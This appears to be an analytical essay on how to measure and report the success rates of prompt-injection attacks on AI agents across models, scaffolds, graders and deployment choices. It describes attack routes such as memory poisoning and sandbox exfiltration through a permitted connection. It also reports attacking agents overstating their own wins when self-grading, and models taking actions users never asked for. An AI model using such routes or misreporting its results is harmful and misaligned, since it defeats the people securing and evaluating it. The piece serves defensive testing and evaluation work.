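Lasso Security, a company that sells security for AI systems, provided an example in August 2026 with an attacking agent that tried to make simulated business applications reveal secrets or produce harmful content. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes the experiment. Lasso ran the attacker with five models, each in two scaffolds, the open-source deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. Every combination of model and scaffold tried each of 20 missions five times, for a total of 1,000 runs.

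The study varied the attacker's scaffold and kept the targets the same, so it shows that a tester's software can change the measured attack rate. It is not evidence that a company can make its own agent safer by changing scaffolds.

The two scaffolds had almost the same average success rate across the five models. But Kimi K2.6 won 22 of its 100 runs in deepagents and only one of 100 in the Claude Agent SDK. If the scaffolds were equally good for Kimi, its 23 wins would be split this unevenly about six times in a million. Repeated runs of the same mission are not independent, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

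The cause seems to have been a fault in how the Claude Agent SDK was connected to the models. The SDK communicates in Anthropic's own format, so Lasso needed a translation layer to use it with other companies' models. Lasso's engineer Michael Sromin told TechTalks that the attack fails silently in this translation. Kimi's attacks lasted 14.3 turns on average in deepagents and 1.0 in the Claude Agent SDK.

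An attack that ends after one turn has little chance of succeeding. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a separate study by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested attackers that change their approach after each reply and found that only 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the first turn. Kimi's low rate in the Claude Agent SDK is therefore a real measurement, but it is little evidence of Kimi's ability as an attacker or the strength of the targets. Gringras's map-reduce scaffold had a software flaw that dropped the answer options from its questions, which produced a similar interaction.

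Lasso Security's *Automated AI Red Teaming* page advertises a service that attacks customers' AI applications to find weaknesses, so the company benefits if customers think they need to test more combinations. The turn counts still make the explanation for Kimi plausible. Connecting Kimi to the same scaffold with a different translation layer, or with none, would test that explanation directly.

### Bad cells made by the grader

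Lasso also checked what would happen if the attacking agents graded themselves. The agents claimed 303 wins, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, compared with the true rate of 25%.

These figures imply roughly 720 graded runs, with about 180 real successes and 540 failures. The agents reported about 29% of their failures as successes. A grader with that error rate would record five or six successes in 20 attempts on a cell where no attack works. Retesting the cell with the same grader would reproduce the false rate.

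Sromin recommends a separate judge that does not know which scaffold it is grading and, where possible, a planted secret that a program can look for in the output. Checking for an exact match does not depend on a grader's opinion. Before reporting a bad cell, a tester can also read the records of its successful attacks, which is quick when there are only four.

### Forty runs in one environment

Repeating a test many times on the same computer may not count as replication. Leong's crossed experiment on memory attacks ran each combination of model and defence 40 times at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. The 40 runs in a cell were therefore close to 40 copies of one run, and Leong warns that the intervals leave out differences between environments.

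Those differences could be large. With the tool for reading memories removed, Qwen-3-32B never carried out the attack in 40 runs in April, which by the usual formula puts its true rate below about 7%. In June, the same combination carried it out in all 40 runs, and in a later rerun it did so in none of seven. Chance variation between independent runs cannot explain such swings, so something in the environment must have changed, but Leong did not isolate the cause.

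One unreliable cell also changed a pooled result. A defence that added security rules to the agent's instructions seemed to reduce the average attack success rate from 88.6% to 77.8%. The whole reduction came from Qwen-3.5-122B, whose rate fell from 100% to zero. However, that model's vulnerability without the defence did not reproduce on a freshly started machine. Attacks on the seven models with reproducible results succeeded in every run despite the added rules.

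Correcting for the number of comparisons did not prevent this error. Leong made 108 comparisons and applied a stricter threshold, which ten passed, including the one for Qwen-3.5-122B. The correction deals with chance errors within the experiment, but this error came from treating one environment as typical.

Leong now requires two conditions before claiming that a defence works. The undefended model must be vulnerable again after independent restarts, and the defended and undefended runs must behave alike until the defence acts. The second condition ruled out a result for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose attack rate fell from 100% to zero under another defence, because the two sets of runs had diverged before the defence acted.

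### Zeros that came from the task

Leong's tests of commercial models show how misleading an apparently safe cell can be. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the confidential document to the attacker in 40 runs each. But the user had asked only for a draft and had supplied no content for it, and the three models sent almost no emails to anyone. In a small follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send the email:

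| Model | Attacks that succeeded, draft requested | Attacks that succeeded, sending requested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

For GPT-5.4, an ordinary change in the user's request turned the best possible result into the worst. Even 10,000 runs with the first request would have been falsely reassuring, because the agent rarely reached the point where it could do harm. A fault in the test can also give false reassurance. In an earlier version of the experiment, a bug stopped the memory tool from storing the attacker's instruction properly. GPT-5.1 failed in none of the ten runs with the bug and in all ten runs without it.

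### Repairs that seem to work

Selecting the worst cell also makes repairs look better than they are. Suppose a developer finds the worst of the 200 identical cells, changes the agent's instructions, and tests that cell again. The measured attack rate will fall from about 22% to 5% on average even if the change does nothing. This is regression to the mean. An extreme result is partly luck, so the next result is usually more ordinary.

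To measure a repair properly, the developer needs new results for both the original and repaired configurations. The two sets of runs should alternate over the same period, because companies update their hosted models and filters without much notice. If the developer tests the original on Monday and the repair on Friday, they could mistake the effect of an update on Wednesday for the effect of the repair.

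*The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) used this kind of control in a study of messages between agents. The "envelope" is the information around a message about who sent it, and the defence was a label warning the receiving agent not to trust the message. In the main experiment of 1,200 runs, strong labels reduced the share of attacks that the model failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. To check that this difference did not come from the models changing over time, Han alternated labelled and unlabelled messages within one day. Models again failed to refuse attacks most often when the messages were unlabelled, which supports the direction of the effect more firmly than its exact size.

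Han also found that strong labels helped less when the attacker forged the envelope to make a message seem to come from the user (p = 0.022). Han had designed the experiment to test this combination, so the result deserves more weight than the same p-value picked out of a large table. However, the effect of forgery differed in direction between scaffolds, so the average interaction may not describe any particular scaffold.

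### Evidence that a cell is real

Replication is the first thing to look for. The cell's rate should stay high on new scenarios and after a restart, and preferably also on another day and when another team runs the test. Smaller differences take more attempts to confirm. Twenty new attempts are plenty to confirm a rate near 90%, but confirming the 8.6-point difference between scaffolds in *CLAWSAFETY* would take many hundreds per scaffold.

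Finding the mechanism behind the failure is stronger evidence, because it explains why this combination fails when similar ones do not. Records of successful attacks may suggest a cause, which the tester can remove to see whether the attack success rate falls. In Leong's experiment, some agents that could no longer read their memories found the attacker's instruction again by searching the company's documents. In a separate experiment on GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.1, Leong also removed the document search, and no attack succeeded in 905 runs.

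A real weakness should also persist after small changes, such as a reworded request, a minor software update or a different limit on the length of the model's working text. QwQ-32B carried out the attack in every run of Leong's initial screening but in none of the undefended runs in the main experiment. Leong attributes the difference to a shorter text limit. A failure that depends on such a setting is a poor guide to the model's general behavior, but it may still be dangerous to an operator who uses that setting.

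The three kinds of evidence can disagree. QwQ-32B's 100% attack rate without its memory tool did not recur after a restart, so by the standard of replication, that cell was an accident. But the attack route through the company's documents was a real weakness. When Leong tested it on models from three other developers, attacks succeeded in 39 of 40 runs against Mistral Large 3, 22 of 40 against gpt-oss-120b and 13 of 40 against GLM-5. A tester who dropped the QwQ-32B result when it failed to repeat would have missed the weakness in those three models.

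## Which measure fits a decision to deploy

The right summary of attack rates depends on whether the deployer or the attacker chooses the cell (the combination of model, scaffold and attack) or it is left to chance. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a model in one scaffold, nobody can exploit that weakness against an operator who runs a different scaffold. But if the operator uses that model and scaffold, an attacker may use that attack every time.

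Usually the deployer picks the model, the scaffold and the safeguards, and the attacker picks the attack. The agent's task when the attack arrives depends on its users and is close to random. So a deployer should use only the results for its own configuration, average each attack's success rate over the tasks its users bring, and take the highest of those averages.

Some failures involve no attacker. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, for instance by taking actions nobody had asked for, although this was still rare. The security company NeuralTrust gives deleting infrastructure and moving credentials as examples. Nobody steers an agent towards such mistakes, so the right measure is an average weighted by how often each task comes up.

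### Expected loss

An attack's success rate is only one part of what it costs. The usual formula for the whole cost is

**expected loss = sum over all cells of [ exposure × success rate × harm ]**

Exposure is the number of attacks the agent will face in that cell over some period, such as a year, and harm is the average damage from a successful attack. CAISI's malicious tasks ranged from a harmless email to a ransom demand, so harm can vary between cells even more than the success rate does.

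An operator has to count exposure on the same basis that the testers used to measure the success rate. For its browser tests, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack. An operator who uses those rates should therefore count only attacks that reach the agent. If strangers send 10,000 malicious emails a year and a spam filter stops 95% of them, the exposure is 500 emails a year.

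The formula treats exposure as fixed, but attackers can move their attempts to whichever attack works best. For one configuration that faces N attacks a year, the loss is then at most

**N × the largest value of [ success rate × harm ] among the available attacks**

The loss equals this limit if attackers know the system and want to do as much damage as possible. Most criminals want money instead, and the attack that pays them best may not be the one that hurts the victim most.

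### Two agents and five attacks

Suppose a company is choosing between agents A and B. Of five known attacks, four each succeed against A 1% of the time, and the fifth succeeds 41% of the time. Each of the five succeeds against B 12% of the time. The company expects 100 attacks a year, and each success costs it $10,000.

| Attacks and harm | Expected loss, agent A | Expected loss, agent B |
|---|---|---|
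| Equal mix of the five attacks | $90,000 | $120,000 |
| Attackers choose the most damaging attack | $410,000 | $120,000 |
| Attackers choose, and the fifth attack costs only $1,000 | $41,000 | $120,000 |

If attackers use the five attacks equally often, A is better, because its average attack success rate is 9%, compared with 12% for B. If attackers choose the attack most likely to succeed, B is better, because its highest rate is 12%, compared with 41% for A. If the fifth attack does only a tenth as much harm as each of the others, A is better again. Attackers seeking the most damage would still use the fifth attack on A but would switch to one of the other four on B.

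Most real cases fall between an equal mix and a fully informed attacker. If a fraction t of the attackers know that A is weak against the fifth attack and use only that one, while the rest use all five equally, A's overall rate is 9% + 32% × t. That exceeds B's 12% when t is above about 9%. So if more than roughly one attacker in eleven knows A's weakness, and all successful attacks do equal harm, the company should choose B.

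An attacker who knows nothing about either agent could try each attack once. If the attempts are independent, at least one would succeed 43% of the time against A and 47% of the time against B, so A is slightly safer. But A's advantage may last only until an attack succeeds against it, because the attacker has then probably learned which attack works and can use it again or sell it.

The company may also be able to repair A. If it can close the channel that the fifth attack uses, the highest attack success rate against A falls to 1% and A is better than B on every measure. The company could not tell from an average of 9% that a single repair would help so much.

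### A company with one configuration

A company that runs one agent should use the attacker-choice formula, restricted to attacks that outsiders can deliver to that agent, and can ignore averages over other models and scaffolds. It also has to estimate how many attempts an attacker could make before someone noticed.

An average over several kinds of work can be just as irrelevant. For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, VentureBeat reports no successful attacks in coding but a 78.6% success rate within 200 attempts when the model worked through a graphical interface. Safeguards lowered that rate only to 57.1%. A company whose agent only writes code and one whose agent operates a desktop would need opposite advice about the same model.

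According to NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 in OpenAI's June tests for resisting attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. It scored 0.910 for resisting attacks through function calls, which let the model use tools the developer has defined. If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 9% of the function-call attacks worked. A company that builds its own tools should plan for that rate rather than the 4.5% implied by an equal average of the two scores.

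Published results may not include the company's configuration. Customers of Claude Cowork who turn auto mode off still have the probes that check incoming material, but Anthropic did not include that setting in its browser tests. Their attack rate with Claude Mythos 5 could be almost anywhere between the 0% measured with auto mode on and the 29.7% measured without safeguards.

Even a test of the exact configuration can't cover attacks nobody has invented yet, and it goes out of date when a supplier updates the model. A company also needs to know what happens when a safeguard switches work to another model, as happened with Fable 5.1. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its Codex coding agent easily retry blocked prompts on less capable models. If employees do this, the company is running two configurations and should test both.

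### A developer that does not choose the scaffold

A developer that sells access to a model doesn't know what its customers will build. The scaffold is random from the developer's point of view, but attackers can look for customers with weak scaffolds.

Suppose 95 of a developer's 100 customers use scaffolds in which an attack succeeds 1% of the time, and the other five use one in which it succeeds 60% of the time. An attacker who tries it once on every customer will succeed about four times, as the average of 3.95% predicts. An attacker who knows which five are vulnerable, and tries it only on them, will succeed about three times in five attempts. The developer therefore needs the average to forecast indiscriminate attacks, and a tail measure, such as the mean success rate among the most vulnerable 5% of customers, to estimate how often a targeted attack could succeed.

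The developer also needs to test a range of scaffolds. Anthropic's alignment assessment, which looks for deception and other unwanted behaviour, used a variety of scaffolds and instructions instead of concentrating on particular products. Anthropic's browser tests for prompt injection used only the Cowork scaffold, so they are more useful to Cowork's customers than to a company that builds its own browser agent.

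Attack rates measured without safeguards matter more to a developer than to most operators, because some of the developer's customers will leave the safeguards out. The developer of an open-weight model can't require safeguards at all, because anyone can download the model and run it. No test covers every scaffold customers will build, but a developer can state which tools and permissions its results assume. A customer who adds a command line would then know that the published rate may not apply.

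### A regulator

A regulator has to protect people who never chose the agent, such as the clients whose files it reads. A developer could get round a limit on the average attack rate by adding cells where attacks rarely succeed, and a limit on the worst cell by searching less thoroughly for it.

One remedy is to apply the limit to the highest rate that remains plausible after the test, rather than the measured rate. Suppose a severe attack must succeed less than 1% of the time. A developer who runs 100 attempts without a success has shown only that the rate is probably below 3%, so the agent does not pass. It would pass after 300 attempts without a success, and a limit of 0.1% would require about 3,000. Under this rule, less testing makes approval harder to get, though a developer could still pass by running thousands of weak attacks.

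The regulator would therefore have to control the quality of the attacks too, for example by requiring a common set of attacks and an independent team with a stated budget. A common set needs regular replacement. Anthropic stopped reporting the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and the results no longer distinguished between them.

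A worst-case limit for severe harm suits a regulator best, but it doesn't count what people lose when a useful agent stays off the market. An agent that occasionally leaks a file may still be safer than the overworked clerk it replaces. To judge that, the regulator would need to compare the expected losses from both.

### An insurer with many clients

An insurer seems to have the best reason to use averages, because it pays for the losses of many clients, and small losses at some offset large losses at others as long as the losses are independent. But losses from prompt injection often won't be independent. Anthropic points out that a single attack on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it.

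Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to a hijacked agent. The expected loss is $10 million however the clients' risks are related, but the bad years are very different:

| | Independent losses | One weakness shared by all clients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Mean loss in the worst 1% of years | about $19 million | $1 billion |

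An insurer can start from the average when setting the premium. To decide how much money to hold in reserve, it needs a tail measure of its total losses, which depends on how many clients use the same model and scaffold. Spreading clients over several models would help, though perhaps less than the insurer hopes, because attacks that beat the most robust model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena often worked on the others too.

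The harm term is also hard to estimate. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Multiplying that figure by a success rate from a test would be a mistake. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are shares of successful attempts in test environments, not probabilities of a breach in a working system. Many successful injections do little damage and are never counted as breaches, so the average cost of a success is probably far lower than $5.89 million.

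### What the developers publish

Anthropic gives the most detail of the large developers. Its July card breaks attack rates down by kind of work, number of attempts and safeguards. Its later card for Fable 5.1 includes the fallback to an older model, because Anthropic's customers will encounter that setup.

In September, Anthropic reported that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its card, but that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next release in November.

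Cross gives OpenAI's October results for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which implies that about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. A buyer can use that comparison to rank the two models but not to calculate a loss.

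Google had not published success rates for repeated attempts when VentureBeat compared developers' reports, but an outside test covers Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its newer models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether attackers achieve goals like stealing data or installing ransomware. PromptArmor, which sells security services, says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark in which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon.

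A comparison of two developers' results for the same three models shows how little one score can settle:

| Model | OpenAI's indirect tests, average success | Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The first column comes from OpenAI's August update, as reported by TechRepublic, and the second from Anthropic's July card. The models rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns. A buyer who relied on OpenAI's averages would choose Luna, the easiest model to break in the other test. The differences in the first column are below one point and may be chance, and the models could have changed between the two tests. But the buyer could not tell from OpenAI's averages that Luna might be more than twice as vulnerable as Sol to a persistent attacker.

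The Gray Swan comparison isn't perfectly even either, because Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have had them. That difference should have favoured the competitors, so it can't explain why Claude models did better.

Anthropic's July card reports prompt injection results but sets no attack success rate, average or worst-case, at which Anthropic would delay a release. OpenAI also publishes average rates without setting a pass mark. Anthropic's policy for catastrophic risks does have thresholds, for instance for a model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons.

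### The European code and the NIST guide

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to distinguishing attackers' choices from deployers' choices. Developers who sign it agree to test their most capable models with a high standard of elicitation, meaning the effort to bring out everything a model can do. Testers should match the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse the model, and test it under conditions similar to customers' own, including similar scaffolds and tools.

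The code doesn't set a numerical limit on a mean or a worst case. Instead, developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and explain how they decide whether a model is within them. The code focuses on very large dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, so an agent that leaks one company's email may fall outside its main concern. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework is meant to satisfy.

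NIST's AI 800-2, published as a draft in January 2026, is voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks. It covers how to choose and run a benchmark and report the results, but it sets no pass mark. It counts the tools and scaffold among the test conditions that evaluators should disclose. It offers less help with human attackers and adaptive searches, which tend to find the worst cells.

Neither document specifies which summary a developer should report. A developer who described the test conditions could follow both and still publish a single average.

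### If every system can be broken

One objection to worst-case rules is that they might forbid every agent, including those that would do far more good than harm. Determined attackers have broken every model and defence in the largest public tests, and OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Part of the reply is that attacks cost something. An attacker who gains g from each success, succeeds with probability s and pays c for each attempt makes a profit only if

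**s × g > c**

If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 0.5% of the time, each success costs the attacker $2,000 on average. An attacker trying to steal $500 would lose money, so an agent can be possible to break but not worth attacking. At the 41% rate of the fifth attack on agent A, however, a success costs only about $24.

This argument is stronger for attacks that must be tailored to one victim than for attacks that work on many. If an attack takes $50,000 to develop but works on 10,000 agents, that is $5 per target. Automated attackers such as Shade may lower the cost further. The formula also doesn't cover people who attack for reasons other than money.

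A company can also limit what a hijacked agent can do. If a customer service agent can only issue refunds of up to $50, 1,000 attacks cost at most $50,000 even if they all succeed, and the company can accept that loss without knowing the success rate. Anthropic considers prompt injection especially dangerous when an agent can both read private data and take actions, so removing either ability from an agent that doesn't need it is a good place to start.

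Such limits can fail too. Claude Cowork ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocked most internet connections but allowed those to Anthropic's own service. PromptArmor showed that an injected instruction could make the agent send private data out through that permitted connection. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. A better model did not remove the weakness because it was in the scaffold. Testers therefore have to attack the limits as well as the model.

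Asking users to watch for trouble is a weaker limit. Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to advice that Cowork's users look out for suspicious actions. He thought it unfair to expect that of people who don't program.

The worst-case rule also becomes less strict if it applies only to the configuration deployed. A rule that covered every configuration would reject Claude Cowork because of its results without safeguards, although no customer runs that version. But approval based on the results with auto mode on shouldn't extend to customers who turn it off.

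The objection is decisive against a rule that no attack may ever succeed, but it is much weaker against a limit on the damage a realistic attacker could do to the deployed system, because a company can meet that limit with an imperfect model.

### A minimum reporting set

No single number serves all four decision-makers, but one set of results could. Most of what it needs is information that testers already have when they finish. Anthropic's July card is the most detailed of the published examples, and it contains about half of this set:

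| What to report | In the July card for Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Full configuration, including default safeguards and any fallback model | Partly; the browser test leaves out probes without auto mode |
| Successes and attempts for each attack in each kind of work | By kind of work, not by attack |
| Any average, with its weights | Yes; each scenario has the same number of attempts |
| Highest rate, the number of cells searched, and a retest of the worst cell | No |
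| Success within several numbers of attempts | Yes for the Gray Swan benchmark; only 200 for coding |
| Separate rates for severe harm | No |
| What the attackers knew and how much effort they made | Mostly; no cost or hours |
| Share of ordinary tasks completed in the same configuration | Not with the attack results |

The counts for each attack matter most, because readers can calculate most of the other summaries from them. A company can pick out the attacks that could reach its agent, an insurer can apply its own weights, and a regulator can work out the highest plausible rate. Developers who worry that a detailed table would help attackers can publish each attack's channel and goal without its text, and share the full version with customers and regulators in confidence.

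The same table should include the share of ordinary tasks completed, which would help buyers recognize misleading zeros, such as those of the three commercial models in Leong's tests that hardly ever sent an email.

Retesting one suspicious cell takes a few hundred attempts at most, but measuring separate rates for severe harm takes more work because it needs enough scenarios of each kind. A small developer could reasonably start with the exact configuration, the counts and a retest of the worst cell.

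### Evidence from real incidents

All of these measures rest on the assumption that attack rates in tests are related to losses in use, which known cases don't yet establish. Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker steal data without the user doing anything. EchoLeak and the Cowork flaw show that products can fail in the way the tests suggest, but we can't calculate a success rate for such attacks because nobody has published how many similar ones failed.

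To check a test's forecast, an operator would have to record how many attacks its agent read, how many succeeded, how much harm each success caused, and which configuration was running. If a test gives an attack success rate of 2% and the agent reads 5,000 attacks in a year, the forecast is 100 successes. If a careful search of the records finds only ten, the test overestimated the rate for that operator, perhaps because real attackers were less skilled than the testers. Results from many operators would also show whether the configurations with the worst test results have the most incidents, which matters more to a buyer than the exact rates.

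Live competitions can supply some of this evidence sooner. Anthropic used to report results from a programme that paid outsiders to attack its newest model, but in July it was still setting up the programme for Opus 5. PromptArmor bases its test attacks on methods it has seen in real products, which should make them more realistic. Neither source replaces records from ordinary use, since paid participants may choose different targets from criminals.

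Such records could also show whether attackers choose the cell or reach it by chance. Records of successful attacks alone would be misleading. If attackers used the five attacks on agent A equally often, the fifth would still account for 91% of the successes because it works far more often than the others. An investigator who saw only those successes might conclude that attackers were deliberately targeting the weak point.

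Failed attempts help show whether attackers use all five attacks equally or favor the fifth. The fifth attack makes up 20% of all attempts in an equal mix, and nearly all of them if every attacker knows about it. Agent B becomes the better choice once that share passes 27.5%, assuming the attacks do equal harm. About 240 recorded attacks would give the operator an 80% chance of telling a share of 27.5% from one of 20%. The record must include attacks that the agent's monitors missed, because monitors are likely to catch crude attacks more often than good ones.
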